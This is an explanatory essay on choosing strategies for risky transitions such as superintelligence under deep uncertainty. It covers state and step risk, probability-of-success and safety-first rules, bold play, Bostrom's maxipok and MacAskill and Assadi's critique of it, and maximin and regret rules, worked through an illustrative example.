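# Choosing strategies for managing risky transitions under deep uncertainty

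## Why no strategy for a dangerous transition can be guaranteed

A risky transition is a change from one condition of society to another that could go badly and irreversibly wrong. The usual example is the introduction of a powerful new technology. Several groups of researchers study how to choose a strategy for such a transition. Decision theorists, mostly philosophers and economists, work out rules for rational choice. Engineers and policy analysts have developed a field called decision-making under deep uncertainty. A third group studies existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. All of them have to accept that any plan could fail, depending on what the world turns out to be like.

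Some plans are still better than others. Other things being equal, a plan that fails only if the technology has a rare flaw is clearly better than one that fails unless everything goes right. Such comparisons are harder when the probabilities are unknown or disputed. The plans to compare are strategies, which cover the whole transition, including how to respond as events unfold. For example, "Build the technology, test it for ten years, and withdraw it if the tests go badly" is one strategy, even though it contains several decisions.

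### The risk of crossing and the risk of staying put

Even never making the transition may not be safe, because disaster could strike while people put it off. The yearly probability of such a disaster is the background risk, while the probability that the transition itself ends in disaster is the transition risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls them "state risk" and "step risk" respectively. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates background risk with asteroids. Unless someone deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. Transition risk generally doesn't build up in this way, because it comes from the transition itself, whenever that happens.

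In the simplest case, the yearly background risk is a constant *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years without disaster is (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* were 0.1%, for illustration, that chance would be about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years, and it would keep falling toward zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if technology froze forever at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, catastrophe would eventually come, however small that risk.

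How worrying this is depends on the size of *h*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. If that were the only background risk, people could wait a very long time with little risk. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on man-made risks, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, for which there is no comparably long record. Their paper also describes a case that favours stopping. If the danger comes from a series of hazardous experiments, stagnation lowers the total risk because the later experiments are never run, whereas running an experiment sooner does not change its danger.

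In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that accumulates, so the patient has no risk-free option. The analogy is forceful partly because Bostrom counts ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day, as part of the disease, since the paper considers the interests of people now alive. Someone who cared only about the survival of humanity would leave those deaths out and consider the disease much milder. They would still have no risk-free option, because some risk of extinction remains whether or not superintelligence is developed.

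The two kinds of risk also interact. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a one-off risk. Total risk would probably stop rising afterwards, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the new system could prevent later ones. On this view, a delay adds background risk and also exposes humanity to any other dangerous technologies that arrive in the meantime. Bostrom also treats the transition as a single event, but he concedes that this is a simplification and that there may be only gradual advances and deployments, with no single launch.

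### What a guarantee would require

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table, which *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) calls a state-consequence matrix. Each row is an available action, which here is a strategy. Each column is a state of the world, meaning a full description of the facts that affect the outcome and that the chooser doesn't know. (The "state" in "state risk" is different, and refers to a condition that society is in.) Each cell holds the outcome of one strategy in one state. For a bet at roulette, the states are the slots where the ball could land.

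To say whether a strategy succeeds, the chooser needs a success threshold, the lowest outcome that counts as success. Helgeson describes an example by Brown and colleagues about the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. They set the threshold at a 95% chance of fully meeting the demand for water in any given year, then worked backwards to find which changes in rainfall and temperature would push the existing system below it. This reduced the range of possible climates to two states, "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", but "Too Dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one. In discussions of existential risk, people often set the threshold at avoiding existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's maxipok rule does, which groups a mediocre future with a wonderful one.

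A guaranteed strategy is a row in which every outcome is at or above the threshold. Such rows are fairly common for everyday choices but rare for risky transitions. Even when the table for a risky transition seems to contain one, there are reasons not to trust it.

### Why the guarantee is out of reach

No strategy can be guaranteed, partly because nobody can rehearse the decisive event. An insurer can price fire cover because there are thousands of similar houses and a fairly steady share of them burns each year. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) pointed out that this method fails when a situation is "in a high degree unique", because there is no group of similar cases to count. Engineers can usefully test components, run simulations and hold small trials. But a full-scale trial would mean going through the transition itself, and a small trial will miss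 any failure that appears only at full scale.

Long experience of normal conditions is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a dangerous transition. In the introduction to the 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues cite Alan Greenspan's testimony during the 2008 financial crisis. Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted that he had found a flaw in a model of how the economy works, after forty years or more of evidence that the model worked very well.

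Knight thought that people facing a unique choice still estimate a probability, as so many successes in so many trials, and act on it as they would on any other. But they have no record to check the estimate against, and they cannot rely on gains in other cases to offset a loss, as an insurer can. Knight thought a sensible person would rarely treat a single decision as completely isolated. The one exception he allowed was a decision that puts the person's whole fortune or life at stake. A transition that could end in extinction falls under this exception because it puts everyone's life at stake.

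A strategy can also fail from causes that no model includes. A risk calculation covers only the mechanisms its makers put into it, and they may have made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, sorts the possible mistakes into errors of theory (roughly, the underlying science is wrong), errors of model (the science is right but the simplified picture of this case is wrong) and errors of calculation (someone got the arithmetic wrong).

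The safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how much the chance of a mistake can matter. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The same work reviews how often scientists make mistakes, including a finding that about one in ten articles in two elite journals had flawed statistical results, and suggests a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment is in error. These rates come from a different kind of research, so they are at best a rough guide, and a flawed assessment would not make disaster likely. But suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in ten million. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 10⁻⁹, which is tiny but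 10³¹ times the original figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg admit that their reasoning also applies to their own paper. More careful analysis can reduce the chance of a mistake, but it does not seem able to eliminate it.

The remaining obstacle is that other people respond. A strategy that looks excellent if nobody else reacts may provoke a reaction that defeats it. Forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel between England and France mostly left out competition from low-cost airlines and the prices that ferry operators would set in response. Marchau and colleagues report that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the predicted traffic. The losses in that case were financial, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more dangerous version, in which a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI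 and its rivals respond with preventive sabotage.

This also creates a technical problem for the table. Helgeson gives the standard advice that the states should not depend on the chooser's action, or the usual methods of calculation go wrong. "The rival launches first" is therefore a poor choice of state, because whether it happens depends partly on how long the chooser waits. "The rival will launch first if given the time" is better, because it describes what the rival is disposed to do and can be true whichever strategy the chooser adopts.

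### Risk, uncertainty and possibilities nobody has thought of

Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned this distinction into a classification of decisions, which *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) treats as the best-known one. Under certainty, each action leads to a known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or do not even make sense.

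That last category includes both people who can list three possible futures and people who cannot list any, though the first group is in a much better position. Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a finer scale in 2003. In Marchau and colleagues' version, Level 1 covers cases where the past is a good enough guide that nobody needs to measure the uncertainty, such as mail delivery. At Level 2 there are probabilities to work with, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At Level 3 people can name a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, and they might respond by keeping an umbrella in the car. Level 4, deep uncertainty, divides into 4a, where there are many plausible futures and analysts struggle to say which model or probabilities apply, and 4b, where people know only that they do not know.

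An earlier definition of deep uncertainty puts more weight on disagreement. In a 2003 study for the research institute RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes applied the term to cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement matters because a transition usually affects many people, each of whom may hold a firm estimate that the others reject. Disputes about value are somewhat different, and stipulating a success threshold settles part of them. From here on, deep uncertainty therefore means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the models linking actions to outcomes.

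Failing to think of a possibility is worse than not knowing how likely it is. Philosophers and economists call this "unawareness", which Mogensen and Thorstad describe as failing to consider or conceive of some state, act or outcome that bears on the decision. Knight had already recognized that some events are so revolutionary and unexpected that it would hardly be fair to call a failure to foresee them an error of judgment. In the table, unawareness is a missing row or column, or an outcome that nobody knew to write into a cell. Assigning probabilities to the existing columns doesn't make up for a missing one, so a strategy that passes in every listed state is guaranteed only for those states.

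Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a strategy which does well across many known possibilities would also tend to do well in unknown ones, but they are not sure they would endorse it. Their caution seems right, since the argument depends on the unknown dangers resembling the known ones.

### A small example

Suppose a society can introduce a powerful technology at once (*Go now*), introduce it after years of safety work (*Prepare first*), or give it up (*Stop*). The world is in one of three states. In state E, the technology is easily made safe. In state M, it is safe only after long preparation. In state R, delay fails because a rival acts first. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, with a success threshold of 50, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

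| Strategy | E: easily made safe | M: needs long preparation | R: rival acts first if there is delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Go now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare first | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 | 20 |

*Go now* succeeds in E and R but ends in complete disaster in M. *Prepare first* succeeds in E, where the delay loses only some of the benefits, and in M, but fails in R, where the preparations come too late. *Stop* never reaches 50, because the society gives up the benefits and still faces the background risk, and in R the rival introduces the technology anyway. But *Stop* also never falls below 20, which will matter to anyone who cares how bad a failure is, not only whether it happens.

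Each of the three strategies (rows) has an outcome below 50 in at least one state (column), so none is guaranteed to succeed. But every state has at least one strategy that scores 70 or more. A society could therefore always succeed if it knew which state it was in, but it must choose a strategy before it knows.

The decision in the table is easier than most real ones. It has only three states, everyone accepts the outcomes in the cells, and only the probabilities are missing, which puts it at Level 3 on Walker's scale. The uncertainty would be deep if, for instance, experts also disagreed about whether *Prepare first* would yield 70 in state M, or if there were a fourth state that nobody had thought to add, in which the technology cannot be made safe at all.

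## Maximising the probability of success

When no strategy is certain to work, a natural fallback is to choose the one most likely to work. This rule requires a success threshold, *t*, and a probability for each state of the world. A strategy's probability of success is the total probability of the states in which its outcome, *X*, is at least *t*. The rule is to choose the strategy with the highest *P*(*X* ≥ *t*).

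In the running example, where the threshold is 50, the probability of success is *P*(E) + *P*(R) for *Go now*, *P*(E) + *P*(M) for *Prepare first*, and zero for *Stop*. Both sums include *P*(E), so *Prepare first* has the highest probability of success exactly when M is more likely than R. People who disagree about the probability of E can therefore still agree on a strategy if they agree on whether M or R is more likely.

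### A special case of expected utility

The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and a strategy's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If every outcome at or above the threshold has a utility of 1 and every outcome below it has a utility of 0, expected utility is 1 × *P*(success) + 0 × *P*(failure), which equals the probability of success. Maximising the probability of success therefore maximises expected utility, on the assumption that all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad.

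That assumption can change the choice. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for E, 30% for M and 20% for R. *Prepare first* succeeds with probability 80% and *Go now* with probability 70%, so the rule selects *Prepare first*. But *Go now* has the higher average score, 64 compared with 63. It scores 20 points more than *Prepare first* in E and 60 more in R. Weighted by probability, these gains slightly outweigh the 70 points it loses in M. The 20 points in E don't affect the rule's choice because both strategies succeed there.

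The average is not necessarily a better guide than the probability of success. It treats the step from 0 to 50 as being as important as the step from 50 to 100, and few people would agree with that if 0 stands for the end of civilisation. Maximising the probability of success also requires less precise measurement, because we only need to judge whether each outcome is good enough.

Which strategy is most likely to succeed then depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, any threshold above 30 and up to 70 gives the same successes and failures. With a threshold of 20, *Stop* would succeed in every state. With a threshold of 90, only *Go now* would succeed, and only in state E. Two people who accept the same table and probabilities could still choose different strategies because one of them accepts a much lower threshold.

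### Safety first

The economist A. D. Roy applied the idea to investment in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, 1952). Roy's investor sets a disaster level, which serves as the success threshold, and chooses the portfolio least likely to fall below it. This rule differs from a legal limit on the chance of disaster, which any sufficiently safe option would satisfy. Levy and Sarnat (1972), in *Safety First*, linked Roy's rule to expected utility. *Comment*, a published response to their article, stresses how far Roy's aim of economic survival differed from the aim of maximising expected utility in Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice, which also appeared in 1952.

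To use the rule directly, an investor would need to know the chance of every possible return. *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* describes how Roy avoided this requirement by using Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality holds for any distribution with a mean *m* and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results spread around the mean. If the disaster level *d* is below the mean, the chance of ending at or below *d* is at most σ² / (*m* − *d*)². To minimise this upper bound, the investor picks the portfolio with the highest ratio of (*m* − *d*) to σ.

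If the disaster level is a return of zero, a portfolio with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points has a ratio of 2, so its chance of disaster is at most 25%. A portfolio with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 points has a ratio of 3, which limits its chance of disaster to about 11%, so the investor prefers it despite the lower return. The true chances may be much lower than these upper limits, and the portfolio with the lower limit does not always have the lower chance of disaster.

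The calculation breaks down when the mean is below the threshold. An average result is then a failure, so a wider spread of returns raises the chance of success. Suppose returns follow a bell curve whose mean is 5 points below the threshold. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of success is about 0.6%, but with a standard deviation of 10 points it is about 31%. The "safety first" rule can therefore favour the option with the most variable returns.

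### When the rule favours a bold gamble

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this situation in their 1965 book *Inequalities for Stochastic Processes; How to Gamble if You Must*. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their main example, a game called red and black. A gambler bets repeatedly, winning or losing the amount she stakes, until she reaches a fixed target or has nothing left. Suppose she has 25 units, needs 100, and wins each bet with probability 0.45.

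She can use what Dubins and Savage call bold play, always staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. She stakes 25 units and, if she wins, stakes all 50. She needs to win twice in a row, so her chance of success is 0.45², or 0.2025. Siegrist also derives a formula for a gambler who stakes one unit at a time. If *p* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it, a gambler who starts with *x* units and aims for *a* units succeeds with probability ((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1). The same formula covers larger fixed stakes if *x* and *a* are counted in stakes instead of units.

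| How the gambler bets | Chance of turning 25 units into 100 |
|---|---:|
| 1 unit at a time | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5 units at a time | 3.2% |
| 25 units at a time | 18.0% |
| Bold play | 20.25% |

Small bets do so badly because the gambler loses, on average, a tenth of whatever she stakes. With one-unit bets, she plays about 250 rounds on average, so her average loss is about 25 units, which is all she has. With bold play, she stakes only 47.5 units on average, so her average loss is 4.75 units.

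Bold play is the best strategy for reaching the target when the odds are against the gambler, but small bets are better when the odds are in her favour. If she won each bet with probability 0.55, she would reach the target about 99.3% of the time with one-unit bets and only about 30% of the time with bold play. Small steps therefore make sense when each step is more likely to help than to harm and she can recover from the losses.

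Bold play is not always best if the casino caps the stake. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* identifies ranges of caps where it can fail, and a cap of 30 units in this game would fall in one of them. A gambler also seldom knows her exact odds, but Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the chance of winning. So it is sometimes possible to choose well without knowing a probability, although a gambler who can place many bets on the same game is much better off than a society facing a single transition.

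The more serious problem is that the rule gives no value to keeping the 25 units the gambler already has, because 25 is short of the target. Under the rule, she should therefore accept an almost 80% chance of ruin. That may be wise if she needs 100 units for an operation that will save her life, but it is foolish if 25 units would support her comfortably.

A society could make the same mistake. *Stop* scores between 20 and 30 in the running example, always below the threshold. Suppose the only alternative were a desperate plan with a 1% chance of scoring 100 and a 99% chance of scoring 0. The rule would favour the desperate plan, although its average score is 1. Before using the rule, a society should check whether the possible failures are about equally bad.

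### Uncertain targets

One way to soften the rule is to treat the threshold as uncertain. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that a government contractor often must meet exact specifications, whereas a commercial firm has to guess what its customers will accept. They therefore replace the fixed threshold *t* with an uncertain target *T* and recommend maximising *P*(*X* ≥ *T*).

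When the target *T* is uncertain, a better outcome is more likely to meet it. Bordley and LiCalzi define the utility of an outcome *x* as its probability of meeting the target: *U*(*x*) = *P*(*x* ≥ *T*). This probability rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, gradually if the target is very uncertain and abruptly if it is almost known. If *T* were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, an outcome of 70 would have a 70% chance of meeting it. With the probabilities used earlier, *Go now* would have a 64% chance of meeting this target and *Prepare first* 63%, the same figures as their average scores. But if *T* were certain to lie between 40 and 60, *Prepare first* would have the better chance, 80% compared with 70%, just as with a fixed threshold of 50.

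Bordley and LiCalzi also proved a more general result about anyone who obeys the axioms for consistent choice that Savage set out in 1954. Savage had shown that such a person acts as if maximising expected utility. Bordley and LiCalzi showed that the person also acts as if maximising the probability of meeting an uncertain target, so nobody could tell from the person's choices which of the two they were doing. For example, someone who thinks low targets are the most likely has a utility curve that flattens as outcomes improve, which is the usual sign of risk aversion.

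Maximising the probability of success is therefore compatible with maximising expected utility. The disagreement is about whether the threshold should be sharp, which is a question about what people value.

The translation requires the target to be independent of the outcome it judges. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who wants a good return but doesn't know future inflation. The same return buys less when inflation is high, so the investor should set a separate target for each case. A society might also want different standards in different states, perhaps accepting less where a rival makes everything harder. That is reasonable in principle but easy to abuse. If the society in the example lowered its threshold to 10 in state R alone, *Prepare first* would succeed in every state, but the society would be no safer.

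Maximising the probability of success is also harder when people value several things at once, such as safety, freedom and wealth. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the equivalence between utilities and targets holds for a single measure of value but not always for several.

### Maxipok

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied the rule to humanity as a whole and named it maxipok. Under maxipok, people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom called this "a kind of satisficing rule" because the goal is an outcome that is good enough, not necessarily the best one.

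Survival alone does not meet this threshold, because Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gains anything close to the greatest possible control over nature. A society that gave up an essential technology forever would therefore have failed, even if everyone in it lived comfortably. But a war that killed 99% of people would count as an acceptable outcome if the survivors eventually recovered. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between such a war and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between such a war and peace, because only killing everyone would destroy all future history.

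Bostrom argues for maxipok by calculating expected loss. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that allows 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. If humanity spread into space, or if minds could run on computers, the numbers would be vastly larger.

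This calculation assumes that most lives have positive value, that these values add up, and that a life counts as much if the person does not exist yet. Someone who sees no loss in a happy person never being born would reject it. Even if the assumptions are right, the calculation only shows that reducing existential risk is more valuable than ordinary good deeds. It doesn't show that survival matters more than the quality of the future, because the value of both is multiplied by the number of future lives. If better institutions improved all 10¹⁶ lives by 1%, the gain would be worth 10¹⁴ lives.

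Bostrom did not present maxipok as an exact principle. Both papers describe it as at best "a rule of thumb", since people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe, and Bostrom recommends it only for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humankind. The 2013 paper defends it mainly as an aid to setting priorities, because altruism is scarce and people easily spread it over projects that achieve little. (Bostrom also separates it from maximin, the rule of choosing the strategy whose worst outcome is best.)

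Maxipok can also favour a bold gamble, because it counts both extinction and permanent stagnation as failures. If humanity were otherwise sure to stagnate, maxipok would favour a plan with a 10% chance of a flourishing future and a 90% chance of extinction. The plan might also have the higher expected value, if the flourishing future were more than ten times as valuable as the stagnant one. But most people living comfortably under stagnation would probably refuse the gamble.

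### A safer future that is worth less

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine that advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. Maxipok implies that the world government should be formed, because it raises the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

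To show what this leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*. Write *P*₀ and *K*₀ for a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ for the action. The gain from the action is then

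(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The part before the plus sign, called existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it, called trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In the world-government case, the value of the future without the new government is set at 1. Without the government, *P* is 0.99 and *K* is 1, so the expected value is 0.99. With it, *P* is 1 and *K* is 0.95, so the expected value is 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04.

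The world government is worth having only if it reduces the future's value by less than 1%, or if the risk it removes is greater than 5%. So if a strategy changes the chance of survival by ten or twenty percentage points, moderate flaws in the surviving future usually won't alter whether it is worth choosing, but they easily can if the change is only one point.

The answer also depends on the danger being confined to one century. If the same 1% risk returned every century and only the world government could remove it, the chance of getting through six centuries without that government would be about 94%. If nearly all the value of the future came after that, the world government would be the better choice despite the 5% loss. The case therefore proves that following maxipok can lead to a bad choice, but not how often real choices are like this.

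### Do futures fall into two groups?

Maxipok would be much safer to follow if no action could make a surviving future slightly better or worse. This kind of view, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, holds that possible futures form two tight clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other worth a great deal, and that no action can move the future outside them. If it were true, the only useful thing people could do would be to make the good cluster more likely, and a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure would describe the stakes almost perfectly.

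Bostrom had already said that the usefulness of existential risk as a concept depends on a similar condition. MacAskill and Assadi quote his remark that the concept works best when scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less well when futures vary continuously. The dispute is therefore about whether futures do divide this way.

Bostrom suggests that a good enough civilisation may gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a society that achieved even 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% or more.

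In support, they argue that a person's own needs are fairly easy to satisfy, whereas a moral cause can always use more resources. In an extremely rich future, even someone with a weak interest in doing good might spend almost everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires are also insatiable, such as wanting to live as long as possible, and that people who do spend their wealth on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who never learns what is good, or learns it and doesn't care.

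Another defence is that value has an upper limit that is easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth. Hardly anyone would swap it for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that the utopia has a large share of the value any future could have.

But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving societies to get close to it, and high enough that the present world is still far below it. Misery seems unlikely to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If so, terrible futures could vary enormously in value, and making them less terrible could be worth more than anything else. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of reachable star systems at about 10²². If one solar system could hold almost all possible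 good, while misery could grow with every additional star, even a tiny chance of the worst future would give human survival a negative expected value, a conclusion that supporters of maxipok would hardly welcome.

The last defence is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", might be vastly better than the alternatives. Almost any future not devoted to valorium would then be close to worthless by comparison. In their precise version, the other good uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as valorium.

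The evidence on how widely experiences vary in intensity is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their physical magnitude, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether ten years as good as the best moments of one's life would be worse than three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. Most people would probably choose the ten good years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best moments of their lives. However, human preferences are weak evidence about very different minds, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

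Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might produce it. The value of the future would then depend on how much space each group controlled, and could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. This objection is strongest if there are only a few groups. If there were millions, each with its own values, their differences might largely average out, so that most surviving futures would have a similar total value. Dichotomy would then be approximately true, unless people could shift the values of many groups at once.

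Uncertainty about these questions is also a reason to doubt Dichotomy. Someone who gives weight to both a two-cluster theory and a smooth-range theory must expect some futures in between. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because the two-cluster theory could still dominate if far more value were at stake when it was true. But by the same reasoning, a theory with even higher stakes would dominate that one, and so on without end. They take this regress as a reason to distrust arguments that rely on stakes in this way.

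Maxipok might survive without Dichotomy if every event short of existential catastrophe eventually stopped mattering. Wars and dictatorships have ended before, so perhaps even a flawed world government would fade in time. But MacAskill and Assadi think future technology could make such arrangements permanent. AI systems with broadly human abilities could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against stored originals. Groups that settled distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers. MacAskill and Assadi judge that a permanent arrangement of some kind is at least as likely to arise this century as extinction. Their estimate is hard to test because neither event has a precedent.

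Defenders of maxipok have some good answers. The clearest is that people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter principle, on which any nearly best action in the highest-stakes decisions must also be close to nearly best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit might need to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Someone could reject that principle and still find maxipok useful. To replace maxipok, critics would need a rule people could apply more successfully. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This sensibly widens priorities, but it gives less guidance than maxipok about what to do.

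A weaker version of Dichotomy might also be enough. Perhaps most permanent changes that predictably damage the future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean avoiding them, and a permanent loss of exactly 5% would be a rare exception. A political argument for maxipok is that rival governments could probably agree to avoid extinction much more easily than they could agree on which institutions should last forever.

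A reader's comment under Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, makes the more practical objection that maxipok is useful only to people who know how to reduce existential risk. People who want to reduce the danger from AI might try to slow its development, or they might press ahead in the hope of making it safe before someone malicious builds a dangerous version. If they can't tell which is safer, maxipok doesn't help them choose. The society in the running example has the same problem if it can't tell whether M is more likely than R.

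## Rules that use no probabilities: worst case, equal weights and regret

A society that cannot tell whether M is more likely than R can still choose a strategy using only its table of scores. Statisticians and economists worked out several rules for doing this around 1950. In the running example, the rules recommend three different strategies between them, so leaving out probabilities doesn't settle which strategy to choose.

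The first step is to discard any strategy that is dominated, meaning that another strategy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that researchers nearly all agree on this step but not on what should follow it. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". In the example, no strategy is dominated, because *Go now* is best in E and R, *Prepare first* is best in M, and *Stop* does better than *Go now* in M and better than *Prepare first* in R.

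### Four rules applied to the example

Write *w*(*c*, *s*) for the score of strategy *c* in state *s*. The maximin rule, which Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book on statistical decisions, judges each strategy by its worst score:

choose the *c* with the highest value of min *w*(*c*, *s*), taken over all states *s*.

The worst scores are 0 for *Go now*, 10 for *Prepare first* and 20 for *Stop*, so maximin selects *Stop*. The rule does not use the success threshold of 50, so it can select *Stop* even though *Stop* never reaches that threshold.

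In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed counting the best score as well. Hurwicz's rule uses a number α between 0 and 1, which expresses how optimistic the chooser is, and rates each strategy at

α × (best score) + (1 − α) × (worst score).

If α is 0, this rule is the same as maximin. In the example, *Go now* rates 100α, *Prepare first* rates 10 + 70α and *Stop* rates 20 + 10α. *Stop* comes first if α is below 1/6, *Prepare first* if α is between 1/6 and 1/3, and *Go now* if α is above 1/3. Someone who puts only 40% of the weight on the best outcome would therefore choose *Go now*, even though it could end in complete disaster. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. *Go now* would get the same rating if it scored 0 in R as well as in M.

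Equal weighting goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If nobody has any reason to think one state more likely than another, the chooser treats them all as equally likely and picks the strategy with the highest average score. With *n* states, that average is

(1/*n*) × [*w*(*c*, *s*₁) + … + *w*(*c*, *s*ₙ)].

*Go now* averages 56.7, *Prepare first* 53.3 and *Stop* 26.7, so this rule selects *Go now*. The rule does use probabilities, one third for each state, but only because there is no evidence that any state is more likely than another.

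The remaining rule is minimax regret. Leonard Savage suggested it in a 1951 review of Wald's book, as a less pessimistic alternative to maximin. Regret is the gap between a strategy's score in a state and the best score that any available strategy has in that state:

regret(*c*, *s*) = [highest *w*(*d*, *s*) of any available strategy *d*] − *w*(*c*, *s*).

The rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores are 100 in E, 70 in M and 70 in R, which gives these regrets:

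| Strategy | Regret in E | Regret in M | Regret in R | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Go now | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare first | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Stop | 70 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

Minimax regret selects *Prepare first*. *Stop* looked safest under maximin, but under minimax regret it does as badly as *Go now*, because in state E it scores 70 points less than the best strategy.

Maximin needs the least information about values because it only requires people to rank the outcomes. It would still select *Stop* if *Go now* scored 1,000 in state E instead of 100. The other rules depend on the size of the gaps between outcomes. With that change, minimax regret would switch to *Go now*, since every other strategy would have a regret of more than 900. People may agree on how to rank the outcomes of a transition that might end in extinction or enormous wealth long before they agree on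 the size of the gaps.

### Disasters that no strategy can prevent

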